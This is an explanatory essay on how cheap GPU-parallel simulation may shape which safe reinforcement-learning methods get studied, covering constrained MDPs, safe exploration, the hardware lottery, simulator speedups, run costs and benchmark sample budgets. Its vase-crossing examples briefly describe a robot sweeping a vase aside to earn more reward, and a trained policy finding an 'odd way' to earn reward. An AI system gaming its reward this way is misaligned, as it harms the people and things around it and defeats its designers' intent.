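# How cheap simulation affects which AI safety methods get studied and published

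## The claim and the ideas needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers use it to train robots, often in simulation first. Newer simulators run thousands of copies of an environment at once on a graphics processor (GPU), so collecting simulated experience now takes very little time and money.

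Simulation that takes little time and compute may affect which AI safety methods get studied and published. It makes methods that learn from enormous amounts of simulated experience quick to test, but it may help much less with methods that avoid harm while they learn or that depend on a person's judgement. If researchers publish what they can test quickly, the literature could come to favour methods that need a lot of data, for reasons that have little to do with their merit. No study so far appears to have tested this whole claim, but there is evidence on separate parts of it.

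### Experience and time

A robot has to cross a room full of vases to reach the far door. At each moment, its sensors detect its position and what is nearby, and its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, picks a motor command. The robot moves, perhaps knocking over a vase, and receives a reward, a number that is higher the closer it gets to the door. Each action and its result make up one environment step, or sample, the unit RL researchers use to count experience. A whole attempt at the crossing is an episode.

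A method is sample-efficient if it needs few steps to reach a given performance. Wall-clock time is the real time a training run takes. The two measures can rank methods in opposite orders. Suppose method A needs 50 million steps to learn the crossing, while method B needs only 500,000 because it spends ten milliseconds of computation on each one. On a real robot that takes ten steps a second, A would need 58 days and B would need 14 hours. In a simulator that runs 100,000 steps a second, A's steps take a little over eight minutes, or about 17 if A's own computation doubles the time. B's steps take five seconds, but its computation takes 83 minutes. B is still a hundred times more sample-efficient than A, but its run now takes about five times as long. These figures are illustrative, but the claim depends on reversals of this kind.

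Measurements of complete systems show how much the hardware contributes. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning for Keypoint Positioning* (2026) compared three sets of training software on manipulating flexible, rope-like objects. The one with GPU simulation collected about 13 times more interactions in the same wall-clock time. The three also differed in their learning code, so not all of that difference can be credited to the simulator.

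RL methods differ in how they use each step. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, sorts the common ones by whether they are on-policy or off-policy. An on-policy method, of which proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the standard example, learns only from data that its current policy has gathered. After each update, the robot discards the record of its earlier crossings because a slightly different policy produced them. An off-policy method, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), stores old data, so the robot can learn many times from a single crossing in which it broke a vase. A model-based method learns to predict how the robot's actions will change the room, then plans or trains with those predictions. Murphy presents model-based methods as a remedy where real interactions are expensive.

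### Putting a limit on harm

With reward for progress alone, a robot that saves two seconds by sweeping a vase off a table has done well. To rule that out, safety researchers commonly use the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes an RL task by its states, its actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward. The constrained version adds a separate cost and a limit on it. As Lim and Yoo (2026) define it in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, the agent looks for the policy π that solves

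$$\max_{\pi}\; R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le b,$$

where R(π) is the total reward to expect from policy π and C(π) the total cost:

$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\,], \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots\,].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ is the cost (say, 1 for each vase broken), and $b$ is the limit. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen under policy π.

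Because the constraint applies to an average, it can allow rare but severe failures. If the limit is 0.1 broken vases per crossing, ignoring discounting, a robot that breaks one vase in every ten crossings satisfies it. So does a robot that crosses cleanly 99 times and breaks ten vases on the hundredth. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) points out that the common CMDP algorithms all constrain an expectation, and contrasts them with stricter formulations that bound the probability of a violation or the cost in each state.

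The limit applies to the policy that training is supposed to find, so a robot can break a thousand vases while learning and still meet the limit in the end. Avoiding harm during learning is a separate aim, called safe exploration, and a breach of a safety limit while the agent is still learning is called a training violation. Some algorithms pursue both aims. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced one designed to keep the policy approximately within its cost limits at every update.

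### From cheap steps to published papers

The claim is that when simulated steps take less compute, some methods become faster to test, so researchers get more results per month from them and those methods come to make up more of the published literature.

Faster simulation can shift research toward some safety methods only if it speeds up those methods more than others. There is reason to expect that it does. PPO scales easily across parallel environments, which is largely why it became the de facto standard for training robots in simulation, according to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025). But a better GPU does not speed up a person who watches the robot and stops it before it hits a vase.

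But not all safety methods are slow. Lim and Yoo argue that constrained RL suits parallel simulation because its on-policy algorithms already rely on large batches of data, yet they find that safe RL has not fully adopted it. One obstacle is that massively parallel training updates the policy after short fragments of experience, often before any simulated robot has finished its crossing, while a CMDP limit applies to the cost of the whole episode. Lim and Yoo's method starts groups of robots at different points in the episode and combines the pieces to estimate the full cost. The slow uptake fits the idea that ordinary RL benefited from faster simulation before RL with safety limits did, but it fits poorly with the broader idea that researchers rush to whatever runs fastest.

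Faster simulation will produce more results per month only if waiting for experiments is the main thing slowing researchers down. If a twelve-week project includes two weeks of waiting, removing the wait allows at most a fifth more projects a year. If it includes eight weeks of waiting, output could triple. Researchers may also use the saved time for something other than extra papers. Lim and Yoo mention repeated runs for statistical evaluation and faster tuning, both of which could make each paper more reliable without increasing the number of papers.

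Fast methods will fill the literature only if researchers choose topics partly by turnaround time and reviewers accept results that used huge numbers of samples. Even then, an increase in such papers would not show what caused it. Researchers might instead prefer these methods because the resulting robots walk better.

### The hardware lottery

The chain is a special case of an older argument. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) used the title phrase to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

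Hooker's most prominent example is deep neural networks. Researchers invented backpropagation, the procedure that trains these networks, in 1963, reinvented it in 1976 and again in 1988, and applied it to deep convolutional networks in 1989. Wide acceptance took roughly three more decades. Hooker attributes much of the delay to ordinary processors, which handle many kinds of tasks but are slow at the large matrix multiplications that networks require. GPUs, built for video games and animation, do many of those multiplications at once. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, a paper reported doing the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

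The history of neural networks is good evidence that hardware can hold back a sound idea, because the core algorithms existed long before they succeeded. It is weaker evidence about how often that happens. Large labelled datasets became available in the same period, so hardware may not have been the only constraint. We also know about this case only because neural networks eventually succeeded, and we would have no similar record of an idea that never got the hardware it needed.

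In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh, Hooker and colleagues measured how much functionality and speed are lost by leaving a standard combination of tools. They sampled over 60 functions from each of three machine-learning libraries, including both the most popular functions and random picks from every level of use, and tested each on a GPU and on a TPU, Google's specialised chip for machine learning. They found that 22% of the TensorFlow functions failed partly or completely on the GPU, as did 44% of the PyTorch functions on the TPU. Among PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 81.4% were more than ten times slower on the TPU.

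Those tests were short, and Mince and colleagues caution that long training runs may behave differently. They measured friction but did not track whether it led researchers to give up ideas. The third library, JAX, had failure rates of only 2% on the GPU and 3% on the TPU, and some of the new parallel simulators run on JAX, so moving between chips may take little effort for much of RL. Moving from a simulator to a physical robot or a group of human participants is a different kind of change, which the study did not measure.

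### Whether the winner deserved to win

An idea that fits the hardware may also be the better idea. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, two engineers at Google DeepMind, raise this objection on the blog *Computer Architecture Today*. They connect it to the "bitter lesson" of the RL pioneer Rich Sutton, that the methods which make the best use of growing computation win in the end. On that view, deep learning won because it delivered results, and a shared platform lets everyone's improvements add up. They reply that manufacturers then build chips for the dominant algorithms, which makes the alternatives even harder to try. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly holds that concentration on one kind of hardware can speed progress while delaying other ideas. Researchers can also influence hardware, and *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges them to help shape it, so a match between a method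 and a machine does not show which came first.

The objection is strong in RL. If simulated steps cost almost nothing, wasting them is not a serious defect, and method A is the better way to train a robot in simulation. A is no longer better when the robot has to learn in a real room, where each of A's 50 million steps could break something. Whether cheap simulation misleads the field therefore depends on how much learning will eventually happen outside simulation.

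Two natural experiments show that easier access to research tools can change what gets studied, though neither concerns RL. *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) traced the arrival of computers at 184 American universities between 1950 and 1970. It compared fields that had relied heavily on calculation before 1945 with fields that had not, before and after each university got its first computer. Publications in the calculation-heavy parts of the physical sciences rose by 15% relative to the rest. The share of simulation papers grew and the share of empirical papers fell, which is the pattern the claim predicts for safety research. The number of empirical papers still rose, so a method can lose share without researchers abandoning it. Papers that used computers also drew about 20% more citations, so the work that gains share need not be worse.

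*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) studies the Kinect, a motion sensor that Microsoft released for its game console in November 2010. Hackers soon wrote software that let other devices use it, which gave laboratories a cheap way to capture movement in three dimensions. Relative to similar researchers, publications rose by 9% among those already in motion sensing and by 65% among outsiders who took it up. Both groups also spread across more topics, which counts against the idea that a cheap tool must narrow research. But the study measured the diversity of individual researchers' work, and a field can converge even when each researcher in it covers more topics. Among authors new to the publication database, the share with a motion-sensing paper in their first year rose from 1% in 2010 to 2.5% in 2014.

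### Simulation as a safety method

Safety researchers had their own reasons to want simulation. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early agenda for the field, named six approaches to safe exploration, which for the robot among the vases come to this:

- Risk-sensitive criteria: train the robot to avoid rare disasters, for example by optimising its worst crossings instead of its average one.
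- Demonstrations: have an expert steer it across first, so that it has less to find out for itself.
- Simulated exploration: let it break virtual vases.
- Bounded exploration: let it roam freely in a part of the room where even its worst action does little or no lasting damage.
- Trusted policy oversight: allow only actions from which an already trusted policy could recover.
- Human oversight: have it check with a person before a risky move.

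Amodei and colleagues noted that an agent may explore too often or too fast for humans to oversee. They also described simulation as already quite common in robot training. GPU simulators became widespread later, so they cannot have created the practice, though they may have strengthened it.

Mistakes made in a simulator, such as breaking a vase, don't have to be made in the real world. If papers on careful real-world exploration became rarer, the reason might be neglect, or it might be that simulation had removed much of the need for them, which makes bias harder to establish. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) takes the hopeful view that massively parallel simulation can lead to safe control policies, since the physics of walking, docking or driving over a surface can be simulated well enough.

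Simulation does not remove the need entirely. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures every complex situation. They suggested that an agent learn about danger in simulation and then explore more cautiously outside it. *Absolutist AI* (2023) calls training in a sandbox the most straightforward solution to safe exploration, but warns that an agent which keeps exploring after deployment can still try a catastrophic action. The space-robotics paper gives non-rigid objects as an example of what simulators handle poorly. A robot that has practised only on rigid vases may first handle a tablecloth in a real room, where a mistake could break the vases standing on it.

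## How cheap simulated experience became, and what an experiment now costs

For a long time, most RL software for robots divided its work between two chips. The CPU, a general-purpose processor, calculated the physics and the rewards, while the GPU ran and trained the neural network that picks the robot's actions. In *Isaac Gym*, Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021) attribute much of the slowness of RL in robotics to this division, because the CPU could simulate only a few robots at a time and data had to travel between the chips at every step.

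The simplest way to run simulations on a CPU is to give each environment its own thread, a separate stream of instructions. A processor with 64 cores and two threads per core then runs 128 environments at once, and a bigger experiment needs more machines. A GPU can simulate thousands of copies of the same robot together because they all have the same joints and equations.

Moving only the physics to the GPU left much of the problem in place, because each step still needed four transfers between the GPU and the CPU, and a few dozen CPU cores had to do calculations for thousands of robots. The GPU calculated where every robot had moved and sent the result to the CPU, which worked out the observations and rewards. The CPU sent those back to the GPU, where the policy picked actions. The actions then went to the CPU, which turned them into forces on the joints and sent the forces to the GPU for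 the next step of physics. Isaac Gym, a simulator from the chip maker NVIDIA, keeps everything in the GPU's memory. Its physics engine writes positions and velocities into an array, and the learning software reads the same array without copying it.

In a driving simulator, much of the running time can go to work other than physics. *SceneFactory* (2026) compares its pipeline with an older one that put all its traffic scenes into a single physics scene and copied observations to the CPU. The same work took 5,683 milliseconds in the old pipeline and 135 in the new one, a 42-fold gain. Physics accounted for only about half of the old total, so speeding up the physics alone would have cut the time to about 2,800 milliseconds at best, a twofold gain.

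### From clusters to a single GPU

Before simulators ran on GPUs, researchers generated experience faster by adding CPUs. OpenAI used 384 machines with a total of 6,144 CPU cores, plus eight GPUs, to train a simulated robot hand to turn a cube, and almost 30,000 cores for a later project with a Rubik's Cube. Such clusters are expensive and take work to set up. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which describes software for simulating animal movement, lists several things a laboratory has to configure, including job schedulers, fast network links, firewall settings and synchronisation.

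*GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Makoviychuk and colleagues, 2018) was an early demonstration of simulating physics on a GPU instead of CPUs. The team placed hundreds to thousands of simulated humanoids in one scene on an NVIDIA V100 GPU. With 512 humanoids, training with PPO taught them to run in about 16 minutes, using one CPU core. The paper compares this with earlier results that relied on CPU physics. The last column of the table multiplies cores by minutes.

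| Method | CPU cores | GPUs | Minutes | Core-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | 1,440 | 0 | 10 | 14,400 |
| Augmented random search | 48 | 0 | 21 | 1,008 |
| Distributed prioritized experience replay | 32 | 1 | 240 | 7,680 |
| PPO with GPU simulation | 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

The big cluster was still faster, so the GPU mainly saved hardware. The last column overstates the GPU's advantage because core-minutes leave out the GPU's work, which was most of the computation. The humanoids, physics engines and rewards also differed between the studies. The 14-fold saving between the first two rows came from a different algorithm, without a GPU.

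Three years later, Isaac Gym reached the same running score in four minutes on one A100, a newer NVIDIA chip. Makoviychuk and colleagues also repeated OpenAI's cube task. OpenAI's cluster had needed 30 hours to reach 20 successful turns in a row with a simple network, and Isaac Gym needed less than one hour. The comparison is loose because the NVIDIA team changed the reward, left out two of the disturbances that OpenAI had simulated and did not test the result on a real hand. NVIDIA's blog post, *How GPUs Can Democratize Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Development*, gives the time for this result as around 10 hours, which would make the gain threefold instead of thirtyfold.

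The same paper includes a better-matched comparison, in which a humanoid learns to imitate recorded human movement. Training in Isaac Gym took about 39 million steps and six minutes. An earlier implementation took 30 hours on 16 CPU cores, about 300 times as long, to simulate a similar number of steps, so sample efficiency cannot explain the difference.

In the same year, Google researchers Freeman, Frey and colleagues published *Brax*, a similar design that ran the physics engine and the learning algorithm on one GPU or TPU. They reported that it improved speed per dollar by 100 to 1,000 times. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to move well in about ten seconds, compared with nearly half an hour for a standard version of PPO not optimised for parallel hardware. Outside robotics, Synced (2021) reported that DeepMind's Podracer system got through 200 million frames of an Atari game in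 an hour on an eight-core TPU.

By 2025 researchers could install a software package for this kind of work with one command. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) offers dozens of ready-made tasks built on a GPU version of MuJoCo, a physics engine that RL researchers had long run on CPUs. On one A100, PPO trained at speeds ranging from 30,000 steps per second for a humanoid on rough ground to 752,000 for a two-link pendulum. A four-legged robot's initial training on flat ground took under five minutes on two gaming GPUs.

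*Isaac Lab* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's newer simulator passed 900,000 steps per second on a task where an arm and hand grasp an object, and 1.6 million on opening a drawer. Those runs used eight GPUs, so each GPU handled roughly 110,000 and 200,000 steps per second, respectively. In 2021, Isaac Gym reached 150,000 with a robot hand on one A100. The tasks differ, but steps per second on a single GPU do not seem to have risen much since then. Newer simulators add cameras, more detailed contact simulation and easy scaling across several GPUs.

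Engineers are still removing bottlenecks. The version of MuJoCo in Playground spends time on every contact that could occur in a scene, even those that don't occur. Zakka and colleagues suggested fixing this with Warp, a more flexible programming framework. *mjlab* (2026) presents a robot-learning package built on a Warp version of MuJoCo. In a graduate course at Berkeley, students new to RL have used the package to train their first walking robots.

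### Where simulation is still slow

Published speeds measure different things. *GPUSimBench* (2026), a comparison of GPU simulators, divides the number of steps by the time the physics takes. *Isaac Lab* divides by simulation time plus learning time, which is closer to how long a researcher waits. A simulation-only figure can make a training run look much faster than it will be. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Massively Parallel Simulation for Low-Thrust Multi-Revolution Rendezvous* (2026) found that one GPU simulated spacecraft up to 67 times faster than a 16-core CPU, but it measured this using random actions, without running the learning algorithm.

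When a policy learns from camera images, updating the policy can take most of the training time. Zakka and colleagues used PPO to train a policy to balance a pole on a cart from images. Physics, rendering and action selection together took only 9% of the run, so even an infinitely fast simulator would have shortened it by less than a tenth.

Simulation still limits training speed when the physics takes a lot of computation. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a paper on a GPU simulator for surgical robots, reports that in most of its heavier tasks, such as those with fluids, training ran at close to the speed of the simulator alone. Small workloads also gain less from GPU simulation. *ReForge* (2026) applied RL to choosing the quality of streamed video and found that a GPU simulator was worth using only with enough parallel environments.

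Simulation is therefore cheapest when it runs many copies of a robot made of rigid parts, moving over simple ground, with no camera. A robot crossing a room of rigid vases is close to this case. Handling a tablecloth or working near soft tissue is further from it, so simulation saves less money for safety researchers who study harm to soft things.

The cost of published experiments is also hard to work out. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, examined 47 methods papers that named a GPU simulator, and 19 of them did not state how many environments they ran.

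### Better chips and better software

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles roughly every 1.7 years. It was almost flat until mid-2024, then climbed quickly as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

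At 49% a year, a hundredfold gain takes between 11 and 12 years, and the 300-fold gain in the imitation task would take about 14. Laboratories got gains of that size as soon as they switched to Isaac Gym or Brax, so better chips of the same kind cannot explain the gains. Researchers had to rewrite the simulator to run the physics on a kind of chip that many of them already owned.

Training time for the humanoid runner fell from 16 minutes on a V100 to four on an A100, but the A100's peak speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is only about a quarter higher. Its faster memory probably helped too, but by this rough comparison, much of the fourfold gain must have come from keeping data on the GPU and changing the learning code.

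Epoch AI's trend may also overstate how much simulation has gained from better chips. It uses peak specifications and counts fast low-precision arithmetic, which suits neural networks better than physics. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks 32-bit arithmetic instead, and notes that software often adds large speedups beyond the hardware trend. Both series use purchase prices.

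Rental prices have followed a different course. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that the price of a one-year contract for an H100, a common data-centre GPU, rose from 1.70 dollars an hour in October 2025 to 2.35 in March 2026, and that GPUs rented without a contract had sold out. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks advertised prices from October 2024 to November 2026. The median rose from 2.12 to 5.45 dollars an hour for the newest generation and from 1.35 to 1.60 for chips released between 2020 and 2023, which include the A100 and H100. For older chips, it fell from 1.77 to 1.06. The mix of listings changed over that period, so these medians do not track a fixed set of machines.

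A laboratory that rents chips may pay more per hour than it did two years ago. The increase matters less for simulated robots than for large language models, because a robot policy is a small network that trains well on older chips and gaming graphics cards.

### The price of one run

If a robot needs 500 million steps to learn a task, a simulation running at 20,000 steps per second takes just under seven hours. At 620,000 steps per second, which is within the range Zakka and colleagues measured for simple tasks, it takes a little over 13 minutes. A real robot that acts 20 times a second, as their robot hand did, would need 289 days of continuous operation, or 868 eight-hour days if someone had to watch it.

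In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an hourly rental price of $2.74 from an index of actual transactions and a median advertised rate of $3.53. At the transaction price, the slow run costs about $19 and the fast run 61 cents. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because an actual run may use another chip at another speed.

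An 18-dollar saving is too small to decide whether a researcher pursues an idea. The difference in waiting time matters more, because a first run rarely works. Zakka and colleagues explain that a designer writes a reward, trains a policy, sees that the robot has found an odd way to earn the reward, and tries again. In an eight-hour day, a designer can make about 35 such attempts in sequence with the fast simulator, but only one with the slow simulator.

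### The price of a publishable comparison

A paper usually compares several methods on several tasks. It repeats each combination with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the network's starting weights and the random events in training, because the same method can do well with one seed and badly with another. Before that, the researchers tune each method by trying different settings. The total computing time in hours is

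$$H = \frac{N \times k \times m \times (s + h)}{3600 \times v},$$

where *N* is the number of steps per run, *k* the number of tasks, *m* the number of methods, *s* the seeds and *h* the tuning runs for each method on each task, and *v* the steps per second.

An experiment with eight tasks and five methods needs 800 runs if each method gets five seeds and 15 tuning runs on each task. If a reviewer asks for 20 seeds instead of five, the total rises to 1,400. The table gives the time on one GPU or one robot, assuming the same 500 million steps per run and the same rent as before.

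| Steps per second | One run | 800 runs (5 seeds) | 1,400 runs (20 seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620,000 | 13 minutes; 0.61 dollars | 7.5 days; 490 dollars | 13 days; 860 dollars |
| 20,000 | 6.9 hours; 19 dollars | 231 days; 15,200 dollars | 405 days; 26,600 dollars |
| 20 (real robot) | 289 days | 634 years | 1,109 years |

A group with money can shorten the time in the middle row by running the seeds in parallel, since they don't depend on one another. With 31 GPUs, it would finish the slow comparison about as soon as one GPU finishes the fast one, but would still pay the slow comparison's price. A laboratory with one robot would have to buy and maintain more robots to do the same. Researchers whose studies depend on people would have to find more people or get more of their time.

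The last row overstates how long the experiment would take on a real robot, since nobody would choose a method that needs 500 million steps for one. Suppose another method learns the task in 500,000. Each run on the real robot then takes 6.9 hours, the same as the slow simulated run, because the thousandfold gain in sample efficiency offsets the thousandfold difference in speed. The full comparison still occupies the robot for 231 days, not counting repairs or the time spent putting the vases back.

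For the same reason, a low number of steps per second does not by itself make a method expensive. On a humanoid running task, Zakka and colleagues measured about 92,000 steps per second for PPO and 5,900 for SAC, which spends more computation on each step. But they generally gave PPO 60 million steps and SAC only 5 million, so a PPO run takes about 11 minutes and a SAC run about 14. Researchers pay for running time, which is *N* divided by *v*, and a method becomes expensive to publish when that ratio is high.

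These cost calculations make it plausible that a group with a few thousand dollars and a conference deadline would prefer the option in the first row of the table, but they do not show that anyone dropped a method because of its cost.

### How many runs are enough

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, argued that RL papers often draw conclusions from too few runs. Their main example was Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent 100,000 steps, about two hours of play, on each of 26 Atari games. They trained several published algorithms 100 times per game, far more often than the original papers had. They found that comparing algorithms by a single average or median score could lead to quite different conclusions than a fuller statistical analysis did. They urged researchers to report the uncertainty in their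 results, and they linked the use of few runs to the growing amount of computation that benchmarks require.

Isaac Gym's cube experiment shows how much a measured speedup can depend on the seed. OpenAI had reported one seed for its more complex network, which took about 17 hours to reach 37 successful turns in a row. Makoviychuk and colleagues ran five seeds, which took about six hours on average and two and a half at best. Their system was therefore about three times faster than OpenAI's based on the average run, or seven times faster based on the best. Because OpenAI reported only one seed, it is unclear whether 17 hours was typical.

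More seeds reduce this kind of uncertainty slowly. The standard error of an average measures how far the average is likely to be from the true value. It shrinks with the square root of the number of seeds, so halving it takes four times as many. With no tuning, 1,000 dollars would buy about 40 seeds for each of the 40 combinations of task and method on the fast simulator in the example, and one seed for each on the slow simulator. The standard error of the averages would be about six times smaller on the fast simulator.

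A stricter standard of evidence is therefore hardest on slow methods. Going from five seeds to 20 adds 75% to the total compute in every row of the table, but that is less than six extra days on one GPU in the fast simulator and 174 in the slow one. A reviewer's reasonable request for more seeds may make a careful but slow method unpublishable for a small group. Reviewers can avoid some of this harm by accepting fewer seeds with accurate error bars, which fits what Agarwal and colleagues proposed, though wide error bars can still make a good method look unproven beside one tested with 40 seeds.

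Fast simulation does, however, make results more reliable when researchers use it to run more seeds. Safety research needs extra seeds more than most fields do, because accidents are often rare and a handful of runs may contain none of the failures that matter. The benefit is less certain if researchers spend the saved time on tuning instead. A team that tries 500 settings for its own method and ten for its rival's may report a difference that comes mostly from the tuning.

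### Access for small laboratories

Cheap simulation has also let more people run these experiments. Freeman and colleagues wrote that most researchers couldn't afford the hardware and power for large distributed simulators, and they released Brax in a form that ran on Google's free online notebooks. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, makes the same case for Isaac Gym. The Berkeley course suggests that the claim is more than marketing, since its students were beginners.

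Wider access could counteract a bias in what gets studied, because a small laboratory no longer needs a cluster to test an unusual safety idea. This helps only if the idea can be tested in a fast simulator, so the cheapest way for a small laboratory to enter the field is with a method that learns from simulated steps.

The gap between rich and poor laboratories is smaller here than in much of AI. Zakka and colleagues trained a robot hand to turn a cube, using the same settings on several sets of hardware. Training took about 11 minutes on eight H100s and about 35 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a card sold for video games.

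## How many samples reinforcement learning benchmarks allow

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks on which researchers compare methods. In RL it usually has a sample budget, the number of environment steps a method may use before researchers record its score. This budget strongly affects which methods can win. Of the two methods for crossing the room of vases, A needs 50 million steps to learn the crossing and B needs 500,000. B wins on a budget of one million steps because A has barely begun to learn. On a budget of 200 million, both learn the crossing, and A wins if its final policy is even slightly better, because the score doesn't reflect that B learned a hundred times sooner.

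### Atari and the 200-million-frame convention

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), one of the most popular RL benchmarks, lets a program play games for the Atari 2600 console. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, trained each agent for 5,000 episodes of at most five minutes, then scored it over 500 more with learning turned off. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so training lasted at most 90 million frames.

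Researchers first measured training in episodes, which gave better players extra practice because they survive longer in many games. Researchers later counted frames instead. According to Machado and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, DeepMind trained DQN, the agent that launched deep RL, for 200 million frames per game in 2015, and others copied the number so that they could compare their results with DQN's. An agent usually picks one action every four frames, so 200 million frames are 50 million steps, or about 38 days of play. The convention spread while training for this long still took what Machado and colleagues considered a significant amount of computation.

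They also objected to scoring agents only after training, because an agent can play badly throughout training and still get the top score. For the robot, the score would leave out every vase it broke while learning. They proposed scoring agents during training instead, at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) still describes the 200-million figure as a widely recognised benchmark.

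Well-funded laboratories used far more samples. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, found that the largest Atari projects went from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion about five years later, which is more than 47 years of play. DQN needed 9.5 days to train on its 200 million frames, but in 2019 DeepMind's MuZero processed 20 billion in 12 hours using tens of TPUs. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) objected that setting records this way ignored learning efficiency, and argued for a cap of 200 million frames.

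### Continuous control

In continuous control tasks, the agent sets forces on joints instead of pressing buttons, for example to make a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid move forward. Many of these tasks use the physics simulator MuJoCo, and researchers often run them through OpenAI Gym, a toolkit that gives RL tasks a common interface.

No single sample budget became standard for these Gym tasks. Researchers commonly trained agents for one to ten million steps, depending on the task, well below the 60 million that Zakka and colleagues used for PPO on a GPU. Dorner adds that Gym has several versions of these tasks, which may behave differently, and that many papers do not state which version they used. Without a fixed budget, researchers can also stop the comparison at a point that favors their own method.

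### Two hours of play

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) introduced Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows 100,000 steps, or two hours of play, 500 times fewer than DQN used. The paper's method, SimPLe, plays the real game for 6,400 steps, trains a network to predict the next screen and reward, and then uses PPO to train an agent on that network's predictions. After about 15 rounds, the agent has taken about 100,000 real steps and 15.2 million simulated ones.

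A single Atari emulator can produce more than 6,000 frames a second, so it can generate two hours of play in about a minute. SimPLe needed more than three weeks of computation to learn from that much play. Using so much computation to limit the number of real steps makes sense only if the game stands in for a setting where steps are hard to collect.

Kaiser and colleagues reported that SimPLe beat Rainbow, a leading descendant of DQN, in most games, although they had tuned Rainbow for one million steps. Within months, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, adapted Rainbow to the small budget. They updated its network after every step instead of every fourth, started learning sooner, and had it look further ahead when estimating the value of a move. This version matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and beat it in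 17 of the 26 games. Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, raised the number of updates to eight per step, 32 times the usual rate, and tied with an improved SimPLe at 13 games each. Kielak's version finished within a day on eight CPU cores.

So an existing off-policy method had been far more sample-efficient than its published results suggested. Its designers had chosen settings for 50 million steps, which gave them little reason to make it learn more from each step. Large budgets can distort a comparison this way even when nobody has abandoned a method, because researchers never find out how little data the method needs.

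### A billion steps in an hour

Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, allows one million steps and was mainly a test of sample efficiency. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote it in *Craftax* to run on a GPU, about 250 times faster than the original. They then trained plain PPO, which is not especially sample-efficient, for a billion steps. It reached about 90% of the highest possible reward in 51 minutes on one GPU.

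Matthews and colleagues then built a harder game, Craftax, and set two budgets for it. One allows a billion steps, equivalent to more than six years of non-stop human play. They wanted to study exploration and long-term planning without being limited by sample efficiency, and they capped the budget at a billion so that a run would take about an hour on a single gaming GPU. The other budget allows one million steps and tests sample efficiency, though they thought its main value was giving researchers results almost instantly.

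| Benchmark | Year | Steps allowed per task |
|---|---|---|
| ALE, original rules | 2012 | up to 18 million |
| ALE, DQN convention | 2015 | 50 million |
| MuJoCo tasks in Gym | 2016 | usually 1 to 10 million |
| Atari 100k | 2019 | 100,000 |
| NetHack Learning Environment | 2020 | 1 billion |
| Crafter | 2021 | 1 million |
| Craftax | 2024 | 1 billion or 1 million |

### How the budget changes the winner

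It would matter less which budget a benchmark used if the same methods won at every budget. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that they do not, starting from a known bound on regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret after $K$ episodes is about

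$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\,I K,$$

where $d$ is the number of features the agent uses to describe a situation and $I$ measures how badly those features can represent the true value of an action. More features take longer to learn, which raises the first term, but they usually describe the world better, which lowers the second.

Suppose a small model has $d = 10$ and $I = 0.1$, and a large one has $d = 100$ and $I = 0.001$. After 20,000 episodes, the small model's regret is about 7,700 and the large one's is 14,300. After a million episodes, the small model's is about 326,000 and the large one's is 110,000, so the large model does much better. The theorem proves that the ranking can reverse in this way, but it doesn't establish how often that happens, and it covers worst cases for linear models, not deep networks.

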